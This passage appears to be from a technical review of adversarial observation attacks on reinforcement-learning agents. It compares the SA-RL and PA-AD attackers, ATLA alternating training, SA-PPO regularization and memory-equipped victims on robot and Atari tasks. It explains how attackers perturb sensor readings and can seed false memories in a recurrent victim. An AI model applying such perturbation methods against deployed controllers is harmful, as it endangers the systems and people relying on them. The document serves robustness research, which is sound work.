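Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD against the same ordinary PPO victims Zhang and colleagues had attacked with SA-RL. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes and the number of values each attacker must choose per step.

| Task | Values chosen by SA-RL | Values chosen by PA-AD | Reward under SA-RL | Reward under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 636 | 160 |
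| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD does more damage than SA-RL on three of the four tasks. The gap is largest on Ant, where PA-AD also reduces the size of the search the most, as one would expect if the size of the search limited SA-RL. PA-AD did not benefit from more attempts, since its figures come from the best of 50 attackers and SA-RL's from the best of at least 100. SA-RL does more damage on HalfCheetah. Its lead there is about as large as the variation between episodes, but it is enough to show that having fewer values to choose does not guarantee a stronger attack.

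A re-evaluation in 2025 was less favourable to PA-AD. Nakanishi and colleagues trained undefended victims on all four tasks, one set with PPO and one with soft actor-critic (SAC). They then attacked each victim with SA-RL and PA-AD, training each kind of attacker once with PPO and once with SAC. SA-RL was stronger in 12 of the 16 comparisons where only the type of attack differed. This is good evidence against treating PA-AD as the stronger attack in general, but poor evidence that SA-RL is the better method, because many of the gaps are small next to the variation between episodes.

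PA-AD was still the stronger attack on the PPO-trained Ant, where it reduced the reward to −404 and SA-RL got no lower than 511. SA-RL was stronger on the SAC-trained Ant, where its best attacker reduced the reward to −1,953, compared with −1,047 for the best PA-AD attacker. Random noise was enough to cut that victim's reward from 6,583 to 996. When almost any disturbance does serious harm, SA-RL's attacker is not at much of a disadvantage for having to choose 111 numbers.

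Later papers do not always use the name "PA-AD" for the same attack. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that learn a model of what they see, describes PA-AD as a network that outputs the change to the observation directly. That description fits SA-RL, and if the code matches it, the results reported for PA-AD are SA-RL results.

### Results on Atari games

The difference between the two attacks is much clearer when the observations are images. Sun and colleagues trained both for the same number of game frames against undefended DQN victims, and compared them with random noise and hand-designed attacks. The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes, and the hand-designed column gives the strongest of four such attacks.

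| Game | Budget $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random | Hand-designed | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
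| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

Pong scores range from 21, a perfect win, to −21, a total defeat. PA-AD lowers the victim's score from 21 to −21, while SA-RL lowers it by a single point. In every game SA-RL does about as much harm as random noise, which suggests that it learned almost nothing in the time allowed. The same happened in six more tests against victims trained with another algorithm, A2C.

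Not all of PA-AD's lead comes from its director, however. The hand-designed attacks also beat SA-RL in every game, and they use the victim's gradients but do no planning. The gap between PA-AD and the best hand-designed attack is a fairer measure of what planning adds. That gap is large in Boxing, RoadRunner and Alien but negligible in Seaquest.

The budgets in these tests are extremely small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, and the Pong budget is roughly a twentieth of that. An 8-bit image file can't store so small a change, so the attacker has to alter the numbers after the software has converted the picture to decimals. The scores are therefore better evidence of how fragile the networks are than of what someone could do by tampering with a screen or a camera.

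DQN victims seem unusually fragile. Sun and colleagues used the same 100-step attack, with a budget of 0.005, to try to force a Pong DQN and a similar image classifier to give a randomly chosen wrong output. The attack succeeded every time on the DQN and 15 percent of the time on the classifier. They attribute this partly to the training objective. A classifier is trained to score the correct label well above the others, whereas a DQN is trained only to estimate each action's value accurately, and in many game states several actions have nearly the same value. A tiny change to the image can then change which action ranks highest, so the actor can easily make the victim take whichever action the director chooses.

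### The head start early in training

PA-AD also does harm before the director has learned anything. An untrained director makes random requests, but the actor still pushes the victim's policy as far as it can in response, so PA-AD behaves much like MAD. An untrained SA-RL attacker behaves like random noise. The ordinary Ant victim's rewards of 1,759 under MAD and 5,261 under random noise roughly indicate how much stronger PA-AD can be than SA-RL at the start of training.

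Learning curves averaged over ten random seeds show the pattern on Ant, where the victim's reward is already much lower when PA-AD's training begins and then falls faster than under SA-RL. PA-AD also learns faster on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, although both attacks end up doing equal damage. CartPole has two actions and four observed numbers, but Sun and colleagues present it as a case where the victim has more actions than observed numbers. Their results therefore don't show how PA-AD would perform when there are more actions than observed numbers, a case for which they recommend SA-RL.

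The head start probably also makes PA-AD less sensitive to poorly chosen training settings. Sun and colleagues trained both attacks on Walker2d with 216 combinations of learning rates and other PPO settings. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the victim's reward below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its natural reward of 4,472. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. A tester can make up for poor settings by training many attackers and keeping the best, but in alternating training the policy learns against whatever attacker has been trained so far.

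## Running the alternation: the training loop and its settings

The goal of alternating training is a victim that earns a high reward even under the attacker that harms it most. With $\theta$ for the victim's weights and $\phi$ for the attacker's, the problem is

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Taken literally, this formula requires a fully trained attacker for every version of the victim. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers to test one finished victim. Training even one from scratch after each of the victim's updates would be far too slow. ATLA instead keeps a single attacker for the whole run and trains it a little more each time the victim changes.

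### The loop

Each side has its own policy network and its own value network, so a run trains four networks. After initializing them at random, ATLA repeats two phases:

1. Freeze the attacker. Run the victim in the simulator while the attacker alters every observation, and update the victim with PPO when the batch is full. Do this $N_\pi$ times, with a new batch each time.
2. Freeze the victim. Run the two together again, and update the attacker with PPO exactly as in SA-RL. Do this $N_\nu$ times, again with new batches.

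The victim trains first in Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, but the attacker trains first in their prose description. The order hardly matters, since it only determines whether the victim's first batch is collected against an untrained attacker or a barely trained one.

The two sides store different records of a step:

$$\text{victim: } (\hat s_t,\ a_t,\ r_t,\ \hat s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{attacker: } (s_t,\ \Delta_t,\ -r_t,\ s_{t+1}).$$

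In the earlier Hopper example, a joint reading is truly 0.40, the attacker samples a change of 0.20, and clipping that change to the budget of 0.075 makes the reported reading 0.475. If the victim earns a reward of 3, and the next reading is truly 0.42 but reported as 0.35, the victim's record for that joint would be (0.475, $a$, 3, 0.35), which contains no true readings. The attacker's record would be (0.40, 0.20, −3, 0.42).

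The attacker can't simply reuse the victim's batch, because PPO needs experience from the current policies and the victim has just changed. Each needs its own batch, so with equal numbers of rounds and equal batch sizes, only half of the simulated steps go into improving the victim.

While the attacker is frozen, the victim is in effect learning to control a robot with bad sensors. When the true state is $s$, the victim observes $\hat s$ with probability $\nu_\phi(\hat s|s)$, so its task is partially observed. A reported reading of 0.475 could come from any true reading between 0.40 and 0.55. A feedforward victim sees only the current observation, so it has to choose one response to 0.475 that works tolerably for the true readings the attacker tends to report as 0.475. A victim with memory can do better, because its earlier observations help narrow the range. The smoothness regularizer can't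 train the victim to choose such responses, because it ignores the consequences of actions.

### The change that gives PA-ATLA

Sun and colleagues kept the alternation and replaced the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD. In both phases, the director and the actor now produce the altered observation, so the attacker's record becomes

$$(s_t,\ \hat a_t,\ -r_t,\ s_{t+1}),$$

with the director's request $\hat a_t$ in place of the change to the observation. The victim's record and its update stay as they were.

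This small change affects how quickly the attacker responds to a new victim. When an SA-RL attacker's perturbations stop working, it has to learn new ones from fresh experience. PA-AD's actor computes its gradient through the victim's current weights, so it adjusts at the next step, before the director has learned anything. The director's outputs may also stay useful for longer. A target such as making the robot lean back in a given state can still work after the victim changes how it processes its observations, whereas 111 offsets computed for the old network may not.

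Because of PA-AD's head start, a PA-ATLA victim faces something close to the MAD attack from the start, while an ATLA victim spends its first rounds learning to cope with noise. The stronger early attack should make early training more useful, but it could also make it harder for a victim that hasn't yet learned to walk.

For their main comparison on the robots, Sun and colleagues chose the strongest 2021 version of ATLA as the baseline. That version also has a memory and the smoothness regularizer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the swap on a feedforward victim.

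### One round each

Zhang and colleagues set $N_\pi = N_\nu = 1$ in every experiment. They say they chose these values for simplicity and did not tune them.

There is a reasonable case for switching frequently. The attacker keeps its weights between rounds, so over a run it receives as many updates as the victim, and neither side trains for long against an outdated opponent. If $N_\pi$ were 50, the victim could overfit to one frozen attacker and then fail against the next version.

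The theoretical argument for a larger $N_\nu$ is that the attacker's MDP has a worst attacker as its solution only while the victim is fixed, and one PPO update is a small step towards that solution. The victim in ATLA therefore always trains against an attacker that is only partly adapted to it, and a weak attacker was the problem Zhang and colleagues found with training against the critic attack. But each extra attacker round requires another batch of simulation that doesn't directly improve the victim. The 2021 experiments don't show which consideration matters more, because they all use the same ratio.

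The balance depends on the learning rates as well as the counts. An attacker with a higher learning rate moves further in one round, so changing the learning rates can partly substitute for changing $N_\pi$ and $N_\nu$. Zhang and colleagues tuned the attacker's learning rate.

### Training the victim on altered observations

Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that training the victim's advantage function and policy on the true state $s$ instead of the corrupted observation $\hat s$ gave worse results. They attribute this to a departure from the SA-MDP framework. Training on $s$ is possible because a simulator always provides it, and the victim's value network doesn't need to work from corrupted observations because it isn't used after training.

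The victim sampled its action from its policy $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$, so the reward that followed is evidence about how it should respond to $\hat s$. An update that raises or lowers $\pi(a|s)$ changes the victim's response to the true observation $s$ based on what happened when it responded to the perturbed observation $\hat s$. In the Hopper example, the response to a reading of 0.40 would change because of what happened after a reading of 0.475.

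The value network is less clear-cut. In its simplest form, the advantage that the victim computes from its record is

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma V(\hat s_{t+1}) - V(\hat s_t).$$

Replacing the subtracted $V(\hat s_t)$ with $V(s_t)$ would not bias the policy's update, because the victim's choice of action does not depend on $s_t$ once $\hat s_t$ is given. A value network that sees the true state might predict returns more accurately. The reported result doesn't rule out this possibility, since it concerns the advantage function and the policy together, and the damage may have come entirely from the policy. The safe reading is that the policy must train on altered observations, and that training the value network on them too is the published default.

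### A larger entropy bonus for the victim

PPO explores by sampling actions at random around the policy's preferred one. Implementations often add an entropy bonus to the objective, a reward for keeping that randomness. For a Gaussian policy over $k$ motors with covariance $\Sigma$, the entropy is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left((2\pi e)^k \det\Sigma\right),$$

so the bonus pushes the victim to spread its actions more widely.

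In the 2021 experiments, ordinary PPO used no entropy bonus on any of the four robots. For ATLA, Zhang and colleagues found that the victim sometimes needed one, because learning against an attacker is harder and requires more exploration. The feedforward victims used a coefficient of 0.01 on Hopper and 0.0003 on the other three. A plausible reason for Hopper's larger coefficient is that its episodes end when the robot falls. An attacker that topples the victim early leaves it with little experience of walking, and the victim will keep falling in the same way unless it explores other actions.

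Zhang and colleagues don't report a feedforward ATLA victim trained without the bonus, so its contribution there is unknown. The bonus isn't always needed, since their HalfCheetah victim with memory and the smoothness regularizer used a coefficient of zero and still earned a reward of 4,806 under the strongest attack. They tuned the bonus along with the attacker's settings, so a fair comparison on a new task should include some tuning of the victim too.

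### Separate learning rates for the attacker

Zhang and colleagues left the victim's learning rates at the values that worked for ordinary PPO and tuned the attacker's entropy bonus and the learning rates of its policy and value networks. They kept the search small by staying near the victim's values. The selected learning rate for the attacker's policy was a little over three times the victim's on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but a quarter of it on Walker2d and a fifth of it on Ant.

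That leaves no general rule about which side should move faster. It does suggest that the balance depends on the task, which is a reason to be wary of copying one robot's settings to another. The settings for a feedforward victim on Hopper were:

| Setting | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, policy network | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, value network | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.001 |
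| Updates per turn | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 64 units | 2 of 64 units |

The attacker's budget was the usual 0.075. The run lasted 5 million environment steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

The paper's list of training settings omits the attacker's PPO clip width, which is needed to reproduce the run. The clip width limits how far one update can move a policy, so it also affects the balance between the two sides. The released code has a separate option for the attacker's clip width. An example command in Zhang and colleagues' instructions for the code sets it to 0.4, twice the typical value, for attacking an Ant victim. They mark the command as an illustration and warn that the attacker's settings need a proper search, so 0.4 is not a recommendation for training. The place to look for the training value is the configuration files that come with the code for each robot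 and method.

According to the instructions, it is also important to switch off the victim's random action sampling during evaluation. A victim trained with a large entropy bonus then acts without the extra randomness. Leaving the sampling on means measuring a different and probably clumsier policy. The difference could be largest for ATLA victims, since nearly all of them trained with the bonus and the ordinary PPO victims did not.

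### Results for feedforward victims

Reinforcement learning results vary a great deal between runs with identical settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each method and task, ranked them by their reward under attack, and reported the median one. The first four columns of figures below give the lowest attacked reward, which is the smallest average under any of six types of attack. The last two give the natural reward. All the victims are feedforward.

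| Task | Ordinary PPO | Critic-attack training | ATLA | SA-PPO | ATLA, natural | SA-PPO, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 976 | 1,076 | 2,559 | 3,705 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 | 2,908 | 3,138 | 4,487 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 2,170 | 3,028 | 5,417 | 3,632 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 33 | 2,511 | 4,894 | 4,292 |

ATLA outscores critic-attack training by about 700 points or more on each of the four robots. Both methods attack the victim while it learns, and both use the same kind of network, so this is the best evidence in the paper that training against a learned attacker works better than training against a hand-designed one. On Hopper and Walker2d, critic-attack training was worse than no defence.

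SA-PPO trains without a learned attacker, yet its lowest reward under attack is higher than feedforward ATLA's on every robot in Zhang and colleagues' results. They incorrectly write that feedforward ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, and the preprint's only version, posted in January 2021, retains the error. ATLA victims with memory do outperform SA-PPO on those two robots, reaching 1,224 on Hopper and 3,219 on Walker2d.

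The four defeats vary in seriousness. The 100-point gap on Hopper is a tie, because SA-PPO's rewards had a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes, which makes its average uncertain by about 110. The gap of 695 on Walker2d is more than three times the uncertainty from the limited number of episodes, although each figure still describes a single victim. The gap of almost 2,500 on Ant is large enough to be clear without a statistical test.

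On Walker2d and Ant, ATLA earned less than SA-PPO under each of the six individual attacks. On Hopper it earned less under five, but twice as much under RS (2,329 against 1,130). On HalfCheetah it earned less under RS and SA-RL but more under the other four, often by well over 1,000 points. Part of that lead comes from the natural reward, which fell by about half with SA-PPO and by only a quarter with ATLA. A user who expects sensor noise more often than a skilled attacker might reasonably prefer the ATLA victim on HalfCheetah.

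On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO kept all of ordinary PPO's natural reward, while ATLA lost 19 and 30 percent, respectively. One possible cause is that an ATLA victim never trains on unaltered observations, because the attacker is active at every step. The Hopper victim earned more under the critic attack (3,497) than with no attack (2,559). But SA-PPO's Ant victim also did better under the critic attack, even though SA-PPO trains on unaltered observations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

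### Why Ant went so badly

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when the observation has 111 numbers, the main weakness is in the network rather than the policy, so a method that smooths the network directly is more effective. Results under MAD, an attack that exploits networks whose outputs change sharply with small changes in the observation, support this explanation. On Ant, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 1,759 under MAD and the ATLA victim earned only 1,891, while SA-PPO earned 4,662. On HalfCheetah, where the observation has 17 numbers, ATLA raised the reward under MAD from 1,836 to 4,623, so training against a learned attacker can evidently make a network smoother, even though it had little such effect on Ant.

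The other possible cause is the attacker. SA-RL has to learn 111 outputs by trial and error, and on Ant it did so with a learning rate a fifth of the victim's and one update per round. It may never have become strong enough during training for the victim to learn much from it. An attacker trained afterwards had the easier task of attacking a fixed victim, and it brought the reward down to 33. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak attacker would also fail to find the places where the network is jagged, but they suggest different remedies. If the network is at fault, adding the smoothness regularizer to ATLA should help. If the attacker is at fault, a more efficient one such as PA-AD should help.

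### The sweep of regularizer strength

Given how well SA-PPO does, a stronger penalty might make the alternation unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hopper by training SA-PPO with a range of values of $\kappa$, the strength of the smoothness regularizer, and measuring each victim under the strongest attack they could find. They wanted to show that making the network smoother eventually stops helping, as it should if the remaining weakness lies in the policy and not in the network.

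They report that no value of $\kappa$ brought SA-PPO up to the level of the ATLA agent. At the largest value, $\kappa = 1$, the natural reward fell to 1,436, less than half that of ordinary PPO. A victim that does so poorly without an attack is hardly robust, however smooth it is. They used $\kappa = 0.03$ for their main results, which they selected by training 21 victims at each value and comparing the worst-case performance of the median ones.

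The sweep shows that raising the penalty is not enough on Hopper, but it is weaker support for alternating training than it looks. At $\kappa = 0.03$, SA-PPO's lowest attacked reward was 1,076, higher than the feedforward ATLA victim's 976. SA-PPO must therefore have fallen short only of the ATLA victims with memory, and that comparison changes both the network and the training method.

The best ATLA score on Hopper, 1,772, came from a victim with both memory and the smoothness regularizer. Memory alone doesn't explain that score, since a victim with memory and ordinary PPO training reached only 784. But the 2021 results don't include a victim with both memory and the regularizer that was trained without an attacker, so we can't tell from them how much of the 1,772 is due to the alternation.

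## Giving the victim a memory

In the earlier Hopper example, a reported joint reading of 0.475 left the true reading anywhere between 0.40 and 0.55. Memory can narrow that range. Suppose the previous report was 0.40, which put the true value between 0.325 and 0.475 at that step, and the joint can move by at most 0.02 per step. The true value must now be between 0.305 and 0.495, and only values from 0.40 to 0.495 fit both reports. Remembering the previous report therefore reduces the range by more than a third, whatever the attacker's strategy.

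### Lemma 2: the victim's side of the problem

Lemma 1 shows that when the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Lemma 2, which Zhang and colleagues added in 2021, shows that when the attacker's policy is fixed, the victim faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a harder problem. In a POMDP, the agent never sees the state $s$ and has to act on an observation $o$, which it receives with probability $O(o|s)$.

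The proof is little more than a relabelling. If the attacker $\nu$ is fixed and chooses its report from the true state alone, then

$$O(o|s) = \nu(o|s),$$

and the possible observations are all the states that $\nu$ might report. The states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount stay as they were. The best victim against this attacker is therefore the optimal policy of the POMDP.

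Optimal policies for POMDPs generally depend on the whole history $h_t = (\hat s_0, a_0, \hat s_1, a_1, \ldots, \hat s_t)$. A victim that knew the attacker and the environment exactly could compress this history into a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the true state is $s$, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \nu(\hat s_{t+1}|s') \sum_s p(s'|s,a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts where the robot has moved. The factor in front rules out states from which this attacker would not have sent this report. An ATLA victim has access to neither $\nu$ nor $p$, and $\nu$ changes after every round, so the victim has to learn a rougher substitute for this update.

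Zhang and colleagues tried the exact approach on their gridworld, where the worst attacker repeatedly drives the memoryless policy into a trap. They gave the POMDP to the existing solver SARSOP, which returned a controller with 8 internal states. Each internal state prescribes an action, and the next observation determines which internal state follows. These 8 states provided enough memory to earn close to the perfect reward under the same attacker.

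The controller faced the same attacker as the old policy. That attacker was the worst one for the old policy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new one against the controller. The result therefore shows how much a memory can help against a known attacker, which is the only case Lemma 2 covers.

Even with memory, some SA-MDPs have no policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed this for memoryless policies in 2020 and left open whether memory would fix it. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) used the 2020 example to prove that it does not. For a given distribution of starting states, however, a best policy with memory always exists in the finite problems the paper studies. The robot simulators draw their starting states from a fixed distribution, so the negative result matters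 little there.

### Training a recurrent victim with PPO

POMDP solvers can't handle anything as large as a simulated robot, so Zhang and colleagues gave the victim a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent neural network that carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. Learned gates set how much of the old contents to keep and how much of the new observation to add. The victim has one LSTM layer of 64 units between an input layer and an output layer. Its value network is also an LSTM.

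The training rule barely changes. A theorem that Wierstra and co-authors published in 2007 shows that the policy gradient for a POMDP has its usual form with the history in place of the state. PPO keeps its clipped objective, with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|h_t)}$$

and an advantage $\hat A_t$ that also depends on $h_t$. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for the plain gradient weights each action by the reward at that step alone. Taken literally, it would give an action no credit for later rewards, but the advantage in the PPO version does.)

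The gradient takes more computation than before because the action at step $t$ depends on the network's weights through everything the LSTM stored earlier, so the calculation has to run backwards through those steps. Zhang and colleagues cut it off after 100 steps, a tenth of a full-length episode. On Hopper, where one step lasts 8 milliseconds, that is 0.8 seconds. This is ample for checking one reading against the next, but perhaps too short for learning to recognize patterns in an attacker's behavior over a whole episode.

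Memory also complicates the smoothness regularizer. For the feedforward SA-PPO victims, Zhang and colleagues minimized an upper bound on how much a perturbation within the budget could change the action. Computing that bound for an LSTM takes a lot of computation, so they replaced it with two steps of noisy gradient search, which may miss the worst observation.

### The memory becomes part of the attacker's problem

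An LSTM victim breaks Lemma 1 in its original form, and the repair is to add the victim's memory to the attacker's state. Write $z_t$ for the contents of the memory after the victim has read $\hat s_t$, so that $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, \hat s_t)$ and the victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|z_t)$. The attacker's state is now the pair $(s_t, z_{t-1})$, and

$$\hat p(s_{t+1}, z_t\,|\,s_t, z_{t-1}, \hat s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a|z_t)\, p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a).$$

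With this change the argument of Lemma 1 holds again, and there is a worst attacker that depends only on the true state and the victim's memory. But the attacker's state is now much larger. On Hopper it grows from 11 numbers to 139, because an LSTM layer of 64 units stores 128 numbers.

The attacker can now also send a report that does no harm at the time but leaves false information in the victim's memory, then exploit that information later with a report that may even be true.

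A feedforward attacker that sees only the true state cannot plan this, because in a given state it has to treat the victim the same way whatever the victim remembers. A recurrent attacker can, because the victim's memory is built from the reports the attacker sent. By keeping track of those reports, the attacker can work out roughly what the victim remembers without reading its memory. Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM victims against a recurrent attacker, but they don't specify which network the attacker had during training.

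The same distinction appears in work on checking finished controllers. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest change in a sensor's error probabilities that a policy can tolerate before its value falls by more than a set amount. It treats changes that depend on the state and action separately from changes that may also depend on the policy's history. The second set contains the first, so the largest tolerable change is never greater for the second set than for the first.

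Kaplowitz and colleagues computed exact or nearly exact solutions for some small games and found that whether memory still helps the victim once the attacker has it too depends on the game. In one game, the victim chooses between two actions, chance then picks one of three states, and the attacker reports either the true state or one particular alternative before the victim makes its final choice. The game is worth 0.25 to the victim if neither side has a memory and 0 if both do. An attacker that remembers the victim's first action can use a different pattern of lies for each action.

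On a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, by contrast, the victim did better when both sides had a memory. Its value was 0.857 with no attack, 0.759 under attack when neither side had a memory, and 0.817 under attack when both did, so memory recovered about three-fifths of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to adapt the game to get this result. With the default settings, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal whatever the screen showed, so no attack on the screen could do any harm. They therefore started the victim at random from one of two positions that the attacker could make look alike. The game was only 12 decisions long, and their solver takes 20 to 30 times longer for every two steps added to a general game, so a 1,000-step robot episode is not feasible.

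Giving memory to the victim alone can't lower the best reward it can guarantee in either game, because the victim can always ignore what it remembers. The loss in the first game comes from the attacker's memory, so it wouldn't show up in a test of an LSTM victim against a memoryless attacker.

### What each ingredient contributed on the robots

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTM victims with ordinary PPO, with ATLA, and with ATLA plus the smoothness regularizer. The table gives the lowest rewards under attack, with the feedforward results for comparison. As before, each figure comes from the median of 21 victims.

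| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO, LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and regularizer | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |
| SA-PPO, feedforward | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |

Memory alone does little. It adds less than 200 points on Hopper and Walker2d and makes HalfCheetah slightly worse. On Ant it adds 359, but the total is still negative. Training an LSTM without an attacker doesn't teach it to cross-check its readings, because they never contradict each other.

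SA-RL, the learned attacker, reduced the reward of the HalfCheetah victim with memory and ordinary PPO training to −886. Under the five other attacks, that victim's lowest reward was 2,899, compared with 489 for its feedforward counterpart. A tester without a learned attacker would therefore have concluded that memory alone was a strong defence.

Memory helps more when combined with alternating training. Replacing the feedforward victim with an LSTM in ATLA adds 248 points on Hopper, 1,006 on Walker2d, 315 on HalfCheetah and 683 on Ant, in each case more than the same change adds under ordinary PPO. The HalfCheetah gain is smaller than the uncertainty from testing on 50 episodes, but the other three gains are well above it.

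The LSTM also improves ATLA's performance when nobody is attacking. Natural reward rose from 2,559 to 3,487 on Hopper, from 3,138 to 3,920 on Walker2d, from 5,417 to 5,766 on HalfCheetah and from 4,894 to 5,612 on Ant. Zhang and colleagues did not test why, but a victim with memory may be able to act less cautiously after a run of consistent readings, while a feedforward victim has to guard against false readings at every step.

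Comparing the two LSTM victims without the regularizer isolates the effect of alternation, which adds 440, 1,960, 3,371 and 1,229 points in the order of the table. On the three smaller robots, the ATLA victims also trained for longer, 5 million steps against 2 million. Zhang and colleagues say that longer training does not help ordinary PPO victims under strong attacks, in which case the difference would not matter. On Ant, both victims trained for 10 million steps, so that comparison is the fairest, and it still clearly favours alternation.

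On Ant, though, most of the improvement comes from the regularizer. It raises the LSTM victim's score from 716 to 3,765, about two-thirds of the total improvement over ordinary PPO. The gain hardly depends on the order in which the components are added, since adding the regularizer first, to a feedforward PPO victim, gives SA-PPO and a gain of 3,383. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the main weakness on Ant is a jagged network, although a poorly trained attacker may still have contributed. The regularizer also adds 2,321 points on HalfCheetah and 548 on Hopper, but a negligible 20 on Walker2d.

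The true worst-case rewards for all the LSTM victims may be somewhat lower than the table shows. A perfectly trained SA-RL attacker could never do less damage than RS, yet RS was the stronger attack on 4 of the 12 LSTM victims, including all three on Walker2d, compared with 1 of the 16 feedforward victims tested. Memory gives the attacker a larger space to search, so some of the learned attackers probably failed to find the strongest attack.

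The summary that Zhang and colleagues published with their code is even more flattering. For the victim with memory and the regularizer, it lists rewards of 3,663 on Walker2d and 5,058 on HalfCheetah under the "strongest attack". Those are the results under SA-RL, but RS was stronger and reduced the same victims' rewards to 3,239 and 4,806.

### The control that nobody ran

The best victim on every robot combines memory, the regularizer and alternation. The 2021 results can't show what alternation adds to the other two, because neither the paper nor the six settings in the released code include an LSTM trained with the regularizer but without an attacker.

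If the missing victim scored about 3,700 on Ant, training in alternation with the learned attacker would have added almost nothing to the main result. If it scored about 2,500, that training would have added more than 1,200 points.

SA-PPO is the closest available substitute, but a poor one, because it has no memory and used a much weaker regularizer. The regularizer's strength $\kappa$ was 0.003 for SA-PPO and 0.1 for the LSTM victim on Ant, and 0.03 and 0.3 respectively on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues chose SA-PPO's values by search, so stronger regularization presumably did not help a feedforward victim, but an LSTM may tolerate it better. A feedforward ATLA victim with the regularizer is also missing. It would show whether memory still matters once the network is smooth.

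Two comparisons from 2026 retrained ATLA without filling the gap. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* gives every method the same feedforward network with two layers of 64 units, which makes the comparison between training methods fairer but means that no policy has memory.

*RobustRLlib* includes feedforward ATLA and a version with both an LSTM and the regularizer, so comparing them again changes two things at once. The combined version did best of the online methods against altered observations on Hopper. However, those tests used three kinds of random noise and the MAD attack at budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, below the 0.075 used in training, with no learned attacker. The library's MAD attack also requires a feedforward victim, so it is unclear how the LSTM victim's score was obtained. Even with the missing control added, tests like these could mislead, since the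 HalfCheetah LSTM with no robust training also did well until it was tested against SA-RL.

The released code contains the LSTM, the regularizer and the attacks, so running the control should require little more than a new configuration file. Before using the full combination on a new robot, it would make sense to train the control victim, because it needs no second network and no extra simulation for an attacker.

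## Whether the alternation converges

$J(\pi,\nu)$ denotes the average return of a victim $\pi$ under an attacker $\nu$ when episodes start from a fixed distribution of states. The max-min goal of alternating training is $\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$, where the attacker must stay within its budget.

Nakanishi and colleagues state the goal more strictly, as a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ that neither side can improve on by changing alone:

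$$J(\pi,\nu^*) \le J(\pi^*,\nu^*) \le J(\pi^*,\nu) \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \nu.$$

The victim in such a pair also solves the max-min problem. A run that reached an equilibrium could stay there, because neither phase of the loop would produce any improvement, but reaching one is difficult.

### What the theory guarantees

Each phase of the loop has a solution. By Lemma 1, a frozen victim has a worst-case attacker, and by Lemma 2, a frozen attacker has a best victim, though that victim may need memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a finite SA-MDP with a fixed starting distribution also has at least one equilibrium if both the victim and the attacker can remember everything they have observed and done. The victims that belong to an equilibrium are then exactly the ones that solve the max-min problem.

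This result doesn't cover feedforward victims. Zhang and colleagues showed that such victims may have no policy that is best from every starting state. If the starting distribution is fixed, some memoryless policy in a finite problem has the best worst-case performance, but it may not form an equilibrium with any attacker. An equilibrium sometimes requires the victim to choose at random between two plans when an episode starts and then stick to its choice, which a victim without memory can't do.

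Alternating training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, even where one exists. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to fictitious play, a heuristic from game theory that often works well but does not ensure convergence. The paper studies attackers that push the robot's body rather than alter its observations. It cites an analysis in which alternating training was unstable even on linear quadratic regulation, one of the simplest problems in control.

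### Perfect turns that go in circles

A game with a single decision shows how this can happen. There are two equally likely states. Action A earns 1 in state 1, action B earns 1 in state 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The attacker may show either observation in either state. Suppose that the victim begins by trusting what it sees, and that each side in turn makes a perfect response to the other:

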